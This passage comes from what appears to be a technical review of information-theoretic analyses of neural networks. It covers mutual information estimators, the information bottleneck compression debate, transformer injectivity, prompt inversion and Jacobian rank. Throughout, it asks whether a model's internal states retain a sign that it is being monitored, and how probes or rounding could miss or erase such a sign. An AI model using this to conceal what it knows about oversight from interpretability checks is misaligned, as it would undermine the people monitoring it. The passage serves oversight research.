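With a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates a related limit of ln N, or about 20 bits for a million samples. It applies to lower bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Mutual information is the divergence between the distributions of real and shuffled pairs.

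Methods without a guarantee can do much better. McAllester and Stratos fit one probability model to a variable on its own and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtract the second model's average log loss from the first's. On the artificial data, this gave 104.2 nats, and the true value was 106.3. For pairs of related news articles, it gave 120 bits, which no guaranteed bound could reach with a million samples. But the estimate may be too high or too low, since either model may fit badly. For shuffled articles, it gave −2.4 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

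The limit hardly matters for a single fact. A monitoring flag M, for example, has at most 1 bit of entropy, so I(M;Z) is at most 1 bit. If the flag is on half the time and a decoder predicts it from Z with an average log loss of 0.2 bits on new data, then I(M;Z) is at least about 0.8 bits. A decoder may fail only because it is weak, so it is much easier to show that a network has kept a sign of oversight than that it has lost one.

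### Soft entropy in large language models

None of these methods works easily on a large language model. One of the models in *Learning is Forgetting* has 64 layers, each producing 5,120 numbers per token, and binning every number separately would take too much memory. The paper instead uses an existing method called soft entropy:

1. Take the model's internal state at each token and layer, and divide it by its length, so that only its direction remains.
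2. Draw 100 random directions and calculate the cosine between the state and each of them.
3. Apply a softmax, which turns the 100 cosines into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest cosines getting most of the weight. A temperature setting, adjusted for the number of dimensions, controls how concentrated the weights are.
4. Average the weights over all tokens in the sample and calculate the entropy of the result. Divide by log 100, so that the maximum is 1, and average over the layers.
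5. Repeat this using only the states at one particular token, such as "the". Average the results over all tokens, weighted by frequency, and subtract from the overall entropy to get I(X;Z).

The softmax blurs the states much as noise would. Suppose there are two directions and two equally common tokens. One token always gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other always gives 0.1 and 0.9. The state identifies the token perfectly, so the true mutual information is 1 bit. The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit, while the weights for each token have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The estimate is the difference, 0.53 bits (before dividing by the maximum).

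Normalising the states removes any information in their length. If a model marked monitored prompts by doubling the length of its states without changing their direction, this method would give the same estimate with or without the mark. *Learning is Forgetting* defends the choice by noting that cosine comparisons are standard in language processing and that, according to some research, length mostly reflects how common a word is.

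In practice, X also covers much less than the full prompt. Most long passages occur only once, so the paper conditions on the current token alone or on the last two, three or four tokens. Information about anything earlier doesn't count towards I(X;Z), even if the state preserves it. For example, the state might preserve the fact that the prompt mentioned monitoring, but this isn't counted if the mention was 200 tokens earlier. The paper reports the entropy that the last four tokens leave unexplained, and suggests that this residual probably reflects the earlier context. But blurring also contributes to the residual, which is 0.47 bits in the two-token example even though there is no earlier context.

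*Learning is Forgetting* bases its main estimates on 10,000 samples of web text. They are meant for comparing models on the same data, not for measuring the true entropy of a model's states. Using 50 directions instead of 100 changes the values but not the overall pattern during training. The four-token estimates are noisy enough that some models appear to do better than the theoretical limit allows. So the method may be able to rank models by how strongly their states reflect recent words, but it can't show that a model has discarded a particular fact from its prompt.

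### What an estimate must state

An estimate of I(X;Z) can be interpreted only if the noise level or resolution, the input distribution, and the estimator are reported with it. It should also be clear whether the noise or rounding is part of the network or only of the measurement. For the tanh unit at w = 3, the estimate is 3.3 bits with ten equal bins and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Using 1,000 bins raises it to 9.6 bits, while keeping ten bins but restricting the inputs to between 0.45 and 0.55 lowers it to 1 bit.

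The distribution matters especially for signs of oversight. If a dataset has no inputs from monitored situations, the flag M has no entropy, and I(M;Z) is zero for every network.

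## Does training make networks compress their inputs?

In 2017 two researchers reported that ordinary training pushes representations towards minimal sufficient ones, although the loss contains no term that rewards this. They argued that a network spends most of its training discarding information about its input, and that this is why it generalises, or performs well on examples it has not seen. Their report combines three claims that later experiments have separated: that representations cluster during training, that the network discards information about its input, and that compression causes generalisation.

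### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 12-bit inputs into two classes. There are only 4,096 such inputs, so the researchers could run all of them through the network. The labelling rule's symmetry divides the inputs into 64 groups, and inputs in the same group have the same label probabilities. A minimal sufficient representation therefore needs at most 6 of the 12 bits of information, enough to identify the input's group.

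The network's layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, with tanh activations in all but the last. The researchers trained 50 copies from different random starting weights on 85% of the inputs, using stochastic gradient descent and no penalty on large weights. They estimated information by sorting each unit's output into 30 equal bins. They plotted each layer as a point on the "information plane", with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis, and tracked the points during training.

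For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which lasted the remaining thousands of epochs, the layers lost information about the input, while their information about the label mostly kept rising.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of the training method. At first, every batch of examples pushes the weights in roughly the same direction. After about 350 epochs the errors are small, and each push depends mostly on which examples happen to be in the batch, so the weights move randomly among settings that keep the training error low. They argued that this movement makes the weights as random as a low error allows, which in turn makes the input as uncertain as possible given the layer. A network overfits when it learns accidental patterns that hold only in the training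 data, and they believed the compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".

However, when they trained networks on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase removed much of the layers' information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression. So even on their account, compression helps only when the training data are good enough for the network to learn which information is irrelevant.

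### Replacing tanh and removing the randomness

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced both phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. On MNIST, with a larger network and a different estimator, tanh layers compressed and ReLU layers again did not.

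The binned estimate for a tanh unit rises and then falls as its weight grows, as in the earlier example, because tanh is flat at both ends. ReLU is flat only for negative values, so these all share the bin at zero, while positive values spread over more bins as the weight grows.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression, as had been proposed. They removed the randomness by training networks on the whole dataset at every step, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The shift from steady to random weight updates also occurred in networks that never compressed. They also point out a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering affects how much the weights would differ between training runs, but compression concerns how well a layer in one trained network distinguishes its inputs. A wide spread of possible weights does not imply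 that any particular network confuses its inputs. Together these objections leave little of the original explanation, even if compression does occur.

Defenders of the theory have a better answer on measurement. The 2017 paper had already argued that mutual information does not reflect the complexity of a deterministic function, and that adding a little noise fixes this. On that view, binning sets the measurement's resolution. But the bins and noise are not part of the network, and Saxe and colleagues show that networks that compute the same function can then have different measured mutual information. For example, suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by w and the output unit divides by w, so that the output always equals the input. If the input is Gaussian with variance 1 and the researcher assumes noise of variance 1, the hidden unit carries ½ log₂(1 + w²) bits. That is 0.5 bits at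 w = 1 and 3.3 bits at w = 10, although the network computes the same function in both cases.

### Compression without tanh

A second defence is that compression also occurs with other activation functions. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues used a formula from statistical physics that gives the entropy of very wide layers, provided the weight matrices stay random enough. To keep them random enough, they let training adjust only part of each matrix. They generated inputs of 500 numbers by mixing 100 random numbers and adding noise, then trained networks to classify whether the first of the 100 was positive, which made the other 99 irrelevant to the task.

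Information about the input fell in every hidden layer, sometimes after a short rise, with both ReLU and a clipped straight-line version of tanh. The ReLU network reached 99.1% accuracy on new data. When the same researchers trained linear networks on inputs with independent components, information rose throughout. The structure of the data therefore matters as well as the activation function. The information estimates also depend on an assumed noise level, although the noise was tiny and played no part in training.

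Chelombiev and colleagues, using bins that adapt to the range of each layer's activations, also found that compression doesn't require an activation function that flattens out. The amount of compression varied greatly with the random starting weights, and penalizing large weights increased it. Goldfeld and colleagues constructed a two-unit counterexample with "leaky" ReLU, which has no flat part because it multiplies negative values by a tenth instead of setting them to zero. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image network, on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs.

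So compression can occur in networks that don't use tanh, but training doesn't always produce it. Experiments that differ in activation function, data, starting weights and assumed noise get different results, and the dispute would probably have stayed unresolved without an explanation of what the estimates were measuring.

### Clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues studied compression in networks with noise built in. Their simplest example is a single tanh unit with four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide and carry no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart until the noise no longer blurs them together, and the unit carries 2 bits. Then −3 and −1 both reach the flat end of the tanh curve and their outputs merge, which leaves 1.5 bits. When the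 output for 1 joins them, 0.81 bits remain, which is the information needed to identify the class.

With more noise, the three inputs of the first class can never be told apart, so the information only rises as the two classes separate. Whether the same training produces a compression phase therefore depends on the noise level.

On the original 12-bit task, the fifth layer's information about the input rose until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, when representations of inputs from the same class started to cluster. A purely linear network also showed clustering and compression. In the ReLU version, some representations gathered at zero while others moved outwards without limit. These two effects roughly cancelled out, which may explain why Saxe and colleagues saw no fall in information.

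Clustering also happens without noise. Goldfeld and colleagues measured distances between representations in an ordinary MNIST network, where the binned estimate for whole layers stayed at its maximum. After only one epoch, distances in the last two layers distinguished pairs of images of the same digit from pairs of different digits.

There is good evidence that classifiers tend to cluster their inputs by class, though not always. The evidence comes from several kinds of network and does not depend on estimating information. On the 12-bit task, a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, and so stopped most units from saturating, almost eliminated tight clusters. Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), also interprets information-plane plots for deterministic networks as showing geometry. Even *A Generalized Information Bottleneck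 Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), which proposes a new version of the theory, attributes the original tanh result to randomness introduced by the measurement.

### Large language models

*Learning is Forgetting* revives the two-phase account for language models, using the soft entropy estimator. It follows OLMo2, a family of open models with published weights from many points in training. X is the current token or the last two to four tokens, and Y is the same number of following tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both X and Y rises at first. As the loss improves more slowly, information about the current token falls while information about the next one holds steady. The 32-billion-parameter model follows a similar path, and the 7-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern on two other text datasets.

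The 1-billion model completes the first phase but then oscillates and drifts the wrong way. The paper suggests that small models lack the capacity to compress such complex data. In another family, Pythia, however, the 1.4-billion model compresses, while the 6.9-billion model is still expanding when training ends. Both Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model, and the paper concludes that the larger Pythia was undertrained. That is plausible, but it means that size alone doesn't predict compression.

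The paper's larger claim is that training approaches *optimal* compression. Finding the true optimum for a language model is computationally infeasible, so the paper substitutes the line where I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) and scores models by the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z). It acknowledges that this limit is generally looser than the true one. The difference matters when the target is noisy, as the next word of a text is. Take again the label that matches an object's shape 90% of the time, and three representations that copy the shape with different error rates:

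| Errors in the copy | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

All three are truly optimal, because no representation with the same I(X;Z) contains more information about the label. But the nearly useless one has the highest ratio. So the ratio can rise because a representation has lost useful information. This may have happened in OLMo2, since the 7-billion-parameter model's information about both the preceding and the following text falls late in training when the paper uses three or four tokens.

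The line may not be a limit here. I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z) if the representation Z is related to the target Y only through X, but a language model's state also depends on tokens before the last four. For example, in a text where each word depended only on the word two places earlier, a state that recorded the previous word would predict the next word but contain no information about the current one. The paper attributes the few estimates that cross the line to noise in its four-token figures, but some crossings could be real.

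Using one token as X can also make the estimate fall when the model retains more information. In the earlier example of soft entropy with two tokens and two reference directions, one token always gave weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the other gave 0.1 and 0.9, and the estimate was 0.53 bits. Now suppose the model learns to take context into account. In half of all contexts the weights stay the same, and in the other half they become 0.6 and 0.4 for the first token and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. The average weights for the first token are now 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimate falls to 0.19 bits, which looks like compression. But the model now retains 2 bits instead of 1, because its four states are all different and each identifies both the token and the kind of context.

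Something like this may happen in real models. *Learning is Forgetting* finds that models with better benchmark results devote a smaller share of their representations to the current token and a larger share to the tokens before it. The two-phase path is a regularity in how representations change, but it does not establish that the models lose information.

### Does the network destroy information?

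Clustering doesn't by itself destroy information. In exact arithmetic, different inputs almost always still have different representations, both in networks with strictly increasing activation functions and in language models.

A network can destroy information about its input only if it contains rounding, noise or flat regions. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks in which the hidden units under study output only 0 or 1, so a layer of ten units can carry at most 10 bits. They measured only narrow layers, nearly all within the width they considered reliable, about ten units for 10,000 samples. Most of the networks they trained with a penalty on large weights ended with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits of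 information about the input, the amount needed to identify one of ten digits. Its outputs had collapsed almost completely into ten patterns, one for each digit, and no later layer could recover from them how a particular 7 had been written.

These losses were real, but they didn't follow the timing described in 2017. In the networks whose paths the paper plots, there was no initial rise in information. It was highest at the first epoch, because random weights produce random binary patterns. On CIFAR-10, information fell early, before the network had learned much about the labels. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, the last hidden layer lost information and later regained some.

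Lorenzen and colleagues calculated the information exactly for networks with rounded activations, and also found compression in tanh layers on the original 12-bit task, but none in the hidden ReLU layers. The tanh result therefore isn't merely an artefact of binning the activations afterwards. Nothnagel and Geiger object that eight units with 256 values each have about 10¹⁹ possible states, so estimating the information reliably could take 10³⁵ samples. That objection applies to conclusions about inputs in general, but not to an exact count for a fixed dataset.

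Total information can also conceal the loss of a particular fact. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were irrelevant. The network's total information about its input showed no compression. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, during the same period in which it was learning from the other 30. Someone who looked only at I(X;Z) would have concluded that the network was discarding nothing. (The calculation assumes added noise, so the fall means that the irrelevant inputs had become faint relative to that noise, not that they had vanished.)

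Training can therefore destroy information in networks that have a mechanism for losing it. In networks without one, it can weaken the representation of particular irrelevant facts. The compression-phase experiments on ordinary full-precision networks do not show that training destroys information.

### Does compression cause generalisation?

Compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks that never compressed sometimes generalised well and sometimes overfitted badly. Tanh networks compressed and generalised in the original experiment, but compressed and overfitted when trained on only 30% of the data. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the penalty that eliminated compression on the 12-bit task raised accuracy on new data from 97% to 98%. Without the penalty, errors on new data began to grow around epoch 3,200, while two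 layers were still compressing.

Nothnagel and Geiger tested whether compression helps on average by correlating the information left at the end of training with accuracy on new data, for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. Networks that kept less information did significantly worse in 12 combinations and significantly better in four, and there was no significant relationship in the other three. Two of the 12 involve layers too wide for reliable estimates. The correlations ranged from −0.76, where compression went with higher accuracy, to 0.86, where it went with lower accuracy. One reason for the mixed results is that I(X;Z) falls both when a layer loses irrelevant information and when it fails to learn the task.

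Correlations among language models fit the theory better. *Learning is Forgetting* compares 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Models that retained less information about the current token tended to perform better (r = −0.38), as did models with a higher ratio of output to input information (r = 0.52). Information about the next token alone did not correlate significantly with performance.

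The strongest correlation, 0.76, is between benchmark performance and an estimate of how much information the models' states contained about which of two responses human raters had preferred. This estimate does not measure compression. The preferred response in this dataset is often the more correct one, so a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones would be expected both to separate the pairs and to do well on benchmarks, even if neither causes the other. The correlation was only 0.39 on the benchmark for following precise instructions, where information about preferences might be expected to matter most. The ratio of output to input information had essentially no relationship with that benchmark (r = 0.07).

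The paper also reports correlations that control for the number of parameters, but more or better training data could still improve both the representations and the results. Models from the same family share much of their design and data, so the 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent observations.

Experiments that change the amount of compression give better evidence about whether it improves generalisation. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* introduces a training method that alternates between fitting the data and compressing representations. On GPT-2, a small early language model, the method halved a measure of the representations' entropy and improved the cross-entropy loss by 4.8%. In a separate test on multiplication, it improved performance by 35% on problems unlike those in training. These gains suggest that deliberate compression can help, but the method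 also changes training in other ways that might explain them. They don't show that ordinary training compresses representations by itself and that networks generalise because of it, as the 2017 claim held. The experiments on small networks contradict that claim as a general explanation.

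## Reconstructing the input from internal states

An estimate of I(X;Z) can fall even when a network loses no information about its input. Reconstruction avoids this problem, because if the input can be recovered from a network's internal states, those states must still contain it. For language models, a theorem implies that recovering the input is possible in principle for almost any weights, and an algorithm does it in practice for short prompts. Image networks lose more at each layer, though much of that loss comes from their architecture rather than from training.

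### Why different prompts lead to different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, studies decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots. In these models, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The paper proves that, with probability 1, no two different prompts within the model's context limit have the same last-token state. The proof assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

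In a toy model, the only tokens are 1, 2 and 3, every prompt consists of two tokens a and b, and the model computes the state a + wb from a single weight w. The prompts (1, 3) and (3, 2) have the states 1 + 3w and 3 + 2w, which are equal only if w = 2. Among all nine prompts, at least two have the same state exactly when w is 0, ±½, ±1 or ±2. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of these seven numbers, so all nine prompts have different states with probability 1.

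The proof extends this idea to real transformers:

1. The last-token state is an analytic function of the weights, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. Sums, products, exponentials and the other operations in a transformer are analytic, and so are combinations of them.
2. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is therefore analytic too. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a few points on a line or a curve on a plane.
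3. To show that the distance isn't zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in length or in their last token, switching off every layer leaves only the encodings of the last token and its position, which can be made different. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position.
4. There are finitely many prompts within the context limit, so there are finitely many pairs. Their collision sets together still have measure zero, and random initial weights avoid them with probability 1.
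5. Training could cause a collision only by squeezing a region of possible weights onto one of these sets. For almost all weights, however, a gradient step is locally reversible, so it can stretch or bend a region but can't flatten it.

The theorem doesn't limit how close two states can get, so training can almost merge the states of two prompts without violating it. In the toy model, the distance between the states of (1, 3) and (3, 2) is |w − 2|. If training started at w = 1 and each step halved the gap between w and 2, the distance after 20 steps would be about one millionth.

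The result also seems to hold for a model's output, if that means the full list of next-token probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof covers this case. A single word chosen from those probabilities contains much less information about the input.

### Where the guarantee stops

Some exceptions require deliberate design. For example, if two tokens have the same encoding, prompts that differ only by swapping one for the other will collide. The theorem also requires analytic activation functions, which excludes ReLU, because ReLU is zero for all negative numbers but not everywhere. This matters little in practice, since all 18 well-known language models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, use analytic activations.

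Rounding is a more serious exception because it maps a range of numbers to a single value. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer and to other common training methods, but notes that it doesn't cover clipping of weights or gradients, or low-precision weight updates. These practices are common, so the theorem describes an idealised version of most large models.

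On a real computer, some long prompts must produce the same last-token state, so that state can't always determine the exact prompt. Suppose the state consists of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than possible states. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and meaningful ones may never share a state.

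### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether realistic prompts collide by comparing the last-token states of all five billion pairs of passages from a set of 100,000, which included text and computer code. They counted a distance below one millionth as a collision and found none at any layer of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The closest pairs they examined were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

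They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions. However, this test varied only the last token, which the last state reflects most directly.

A third test is more relevant to minimal representations. The researchers took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens and ended each with the same instruction to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" regardless of the passage, and the last layer's state is used only to predict the next word, so a minimal representation would have discarded the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two of these states were still 6.2 apart.

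Rounding the states can create collisions. In models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families, von Strauss found no collisions after rounding the states to 8 bits but a small number after rounding them to 4 bits, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in their tests when they rounded the *weights* to 4 bits, since a model with rounded weights can still compute high-precision states.

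Whether rounding can merge two states depends on how far apart they are. Rounding to multiples of δ moves each number by at most δ/2, so two states with d numbers each can move towards each other by at most δ√d. They can't merge if they start further apart than that. For two states of 4,096 numbers at a distance of 0.62, any δ below about 0.0097 keeps them distinct.

A sign of monitoring might be one word near the start of a long prompt, and none of these tests isolates that case. Von Strauss measured the distance between states divided by the number of differing tokens, and found that the smallest ratios shrink as prompts get longer. But two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so this ratio would fall with length even if the distances stayed the same.

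### Recovering a prompt from all its states

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt exactly. It requires the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one produces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and the number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size.

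SIPIT recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from the internal states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from the internal states of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

SIPIT can recover the word "monitored" from the state at that word, so its success doesn't show that the word can be read from the last state, which the model uses to predict the next token. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but the researchers leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state to future work. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, while SIPIT needs at most about a million trials because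 it works position by position.

A reconstruction can also fail when the internal states have lost no information about the input. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used the states at every position in GPT-2's last layer but searched differently. For each position, they adjusted a continuous vector until it produced nearly the right state, then looked for real tokens near that vector. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

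Common function words caused most of the errors, because their encodings lie close to those of many other tokens. When the method chose the wrong token, the correct one was usually near the top of the candidate list. The researchers could detect failures without knowing the original text by feeding the recovered tokens back into the model and comparing the resulting states with the original ones. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed reconstructions than for exact ones. The failures occurred because the search stopped too early, though someone who saw only the 66.9% figure might have concluded that the states had lost part of the text.

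### Recovering text from one state

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, tried to recover text from the last token's state alone. They trained a small network to convert that state into input for a second language model, which then wrote out the text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the method recovered roughly half of the words. In Llama-3.1-8B, a standard word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to about 0.36 for 64-token ones.

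The method recovered the general topic better than the exact words. Given a passage about the 37th Academy Awards that mentioned 18 films, it produced text about the 80th Academy Awards and 14 films. In a smaller Llama model, word overlap fell to 0.30 for passages of 128 and 256 tokens, while the topic preservation score stayed at or above 0.68 out of 1.

These figures are lower bounds on what the state contains. Recovery improved with each increase in training data, from 10,000 passages up to 640,000, although the gains were shrinking by the end. Recovery also depended on which language model wrote out the text. If the theorem holds for these models, the correct number of films was still in the state, but this decoder couldn't recover it.

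### Image networks

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, by Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, studies nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their convolutional layers apply the same filters to many small patches of the previous layer's output. For each layer, the researchers took one such patch for each of 40,000 images and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct it from the layer's response, then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reconstructs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

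In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from near 1.0 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79. Each score measures how well the layer's own input can be recovered, not the original photograph. In networks with skip connections, information missing from one layer's response may still reach later layers by another route.

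Recoverability depends less on a layer's depth than on whether the layer outputs enough values to represent the input patch. The researchers counted how many directions account for 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches and divided this by the number of values the layer outputs for each patch. When this ratio was below 1, recoverability was close to 1 at any depth. Among four ResNet50 layers of the same shape, one had a ratio of 3.5 and a recoverability of 0.85, while the others had ratios of about 7 or more and recoverability between 0.38 and 0.52.

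To separate the effect of training from that of architecture, the researchers replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and measured recoverability again. They also added four networks trained on smaller images, for a total of 13. On average, trained layers preserved less of the input than random layers in ten networks and more in three. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in one version of ResNet18, but its sign could vary within a network. In SqueezeNet, the difference was +0.167 for layers that reduce the number of channels and −0.130 for layers with larger filters.

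Training seems to have opposing effects that partly cancel. Copying only the directions that the trained filters respond to (their singular vectors) into random layers raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks, while copying only how often the trained units are active lowered it in all 13. Most of the networks discard slightly more of their input after training than before, but these results don't support a general rule that training makes layers discard their input.

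How much of the input can be recovered depends on the decoder, and more powerful decoders did better on layers that compress their input. But in 18 of 20 cases, switching from the linear decoder to the most powerful one did not change whether trained or random weights allowed better recovery.

A layer can also score high despite losing a particular fact, because directions with more variance count for more. Suppose a patch consists of a brightness value with a variance of 100 and a monitoring flag that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has a variance of 0.25. A layer that preserved the brightness perfectly and destroyed the flag would have a recoverability of 0.998. The paper found a related discrepancy in two of the layers studied in a simplified model of ResNet18, where the trained filters carried less mutual information about the patches than random filters did, but had higher recoverability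 when there was little noise.

### How states can be both lossless and compressed

The theorem may seem to contradict reports, such as *Learning is Forgetting*, that language models compress their inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the theorem challenges the bottleneck account, because learning can't work purely by compression if every layer preserves the input. They compared GPT-2 Small's internal states for 1,000 one-token continuations of each of 100 prompts. From the first layer to the last, the smallest distance between states rose from 1.85 to 4.64, while the effective number of directions in which the states varied fell from about 21 to 16.

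The growing distances are weaker evidence than they look, because the state vectors also get longer in deeper layers. Von Strauss found that after adjusting for this, distances in Llama and Qwen models stay roughly stable with depth. In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, the adjusted distances between the closest states did not change systematically during training. This is some evidence that training doesn't push the closest prompts together, at least in a small model.

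In any case, the theorem and the compression estimates measure different things. The theorem asks whether two states are exactly equal, while the estimates ask whether a measurement with limited resolution can tell them apart. Suppose a state consists of one number, which is 1 for an unmonitored prompt and 1.000001 for a monitored one, and the two prompts are equally likely. The states differ by one part in a million:

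| How someone reads the state | Best accuracy | Information about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 100% | 1 bit |
| With Gaussian noise of 0.0000001 | Over 99.999% | Almost 1 bit |
| With Gaussian noise of 0.001 | 50.02% | About 0.0000002 bits |

The noise figures are standard deviations. Without noise, a decoder can subtract 1 and multiply by a million to recover the answer. With noise of 0.001, the same decoder would amplify the noise along with the signal, and no decoder can do better. Storing the state as an ordinary 32-bit number keeps the two values distinct, but storing it as a 16-bit number rounds both to 1, which erases the sign of monitoring even though the model is injective in exact arithmetic.

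States can also be far apart and still hard to read, as with the layer that stored S XOR M in place of the flag. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, the information is still present in the state. That follows in exact arithmetic, but rounding or noise can remove information. As *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) observes, the open question is how the recoverable information is arranged and how it relates to the directions the model uses for prediction.

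### What "the model discards X" can mean

The claim that a language model discards a fact stated in its prompt is almost certainly false if "discards" means that no decoder could recover the fact from the model's states. This holds in exact arithmetic for any model that meets the theorem's assumptions, whatever its training data. The theorem also covers random initial weights, so even an untrained model preserves a mention of monitoring. Finding that mention in a trained model's states is therefore no evidence that training gave the model a reason to keep it.

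A testable claim that a network has discarded part of its input has to specify a decoder, a position, a layer and a level of precision. An example is the claim that no linear probe can detect a mention of monitoring from the last-token state at layer 20, stored at 16 bits. Even if this were true, a nonlinear decoder or the model's own later layers might still detect the mention from that state. Attention could also retrieve it from the states at the words where it occurred.

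## Jacobian rank and local insensitivity

The Jacobian describes how strongly a layer responds to small changes in its input. Researchers can calculate it from the network alone, whereas reconstruction tests what a decoder can recover from the network's states. The Jacobian's rank measures how many independent small changes get through the layer, but it is a poor guide to whether the layer has lost a particular fact. Some researchers nevertheless treat a low rank as a sign that the network has compressed its input.

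### Singular values and the null space

For a layer with n inputs and d outputs, the Jacobian J at an input x is a d × n matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate of change of output zᵢ with respect to input xⱼ. If the input changes by a small vector v, the representation z changes by approximately Jv.

Every such table has a singular value decomposition, made up of perpendicular input directions, the output directions they lead to, and a strength for each pair, called a singular value. A small step of length s along an input direction with singular value σ moves the representation by about σs. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The null space is the set of directions v for which Jv = 0. A small step in one of these directions has no first-order effect, meaning any effect shrinks faster than the step does.

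The dimension of the Jacobian's null space is the number of inputs minus the rank, so a layer narrower than its input always has a nonzero null space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a layer of 200 units has a null space of at least 584 dimensions at every image, whether or not the network is trained.

### Thresholds and units

Exact rank is rarely informative, because nearly every matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. A 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has rank below 2 only if ad = bc, and randomly chosen numbers almost never satisfy this. (ReLU layers can be an exception, because a switched-off unit contributes a row of zeros.) Patel and Shwartz Ziv's local rank therefore counts only the singular values above a threshold ε.

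The Jacobian of f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.01x₂) has singular values of 1 and 0.01 everywhere, so the function's local rank is 1 with a threshold of 0.1 and 2 with a threshold of 0.001.

The count depends on the units of the input as well as on the threshold. Suppose x₂ is a length in centimetres. If we record it in metres instead, the function becomes (x₁, x₂), both singular values are 1, and the rank is 2 at either threshold.

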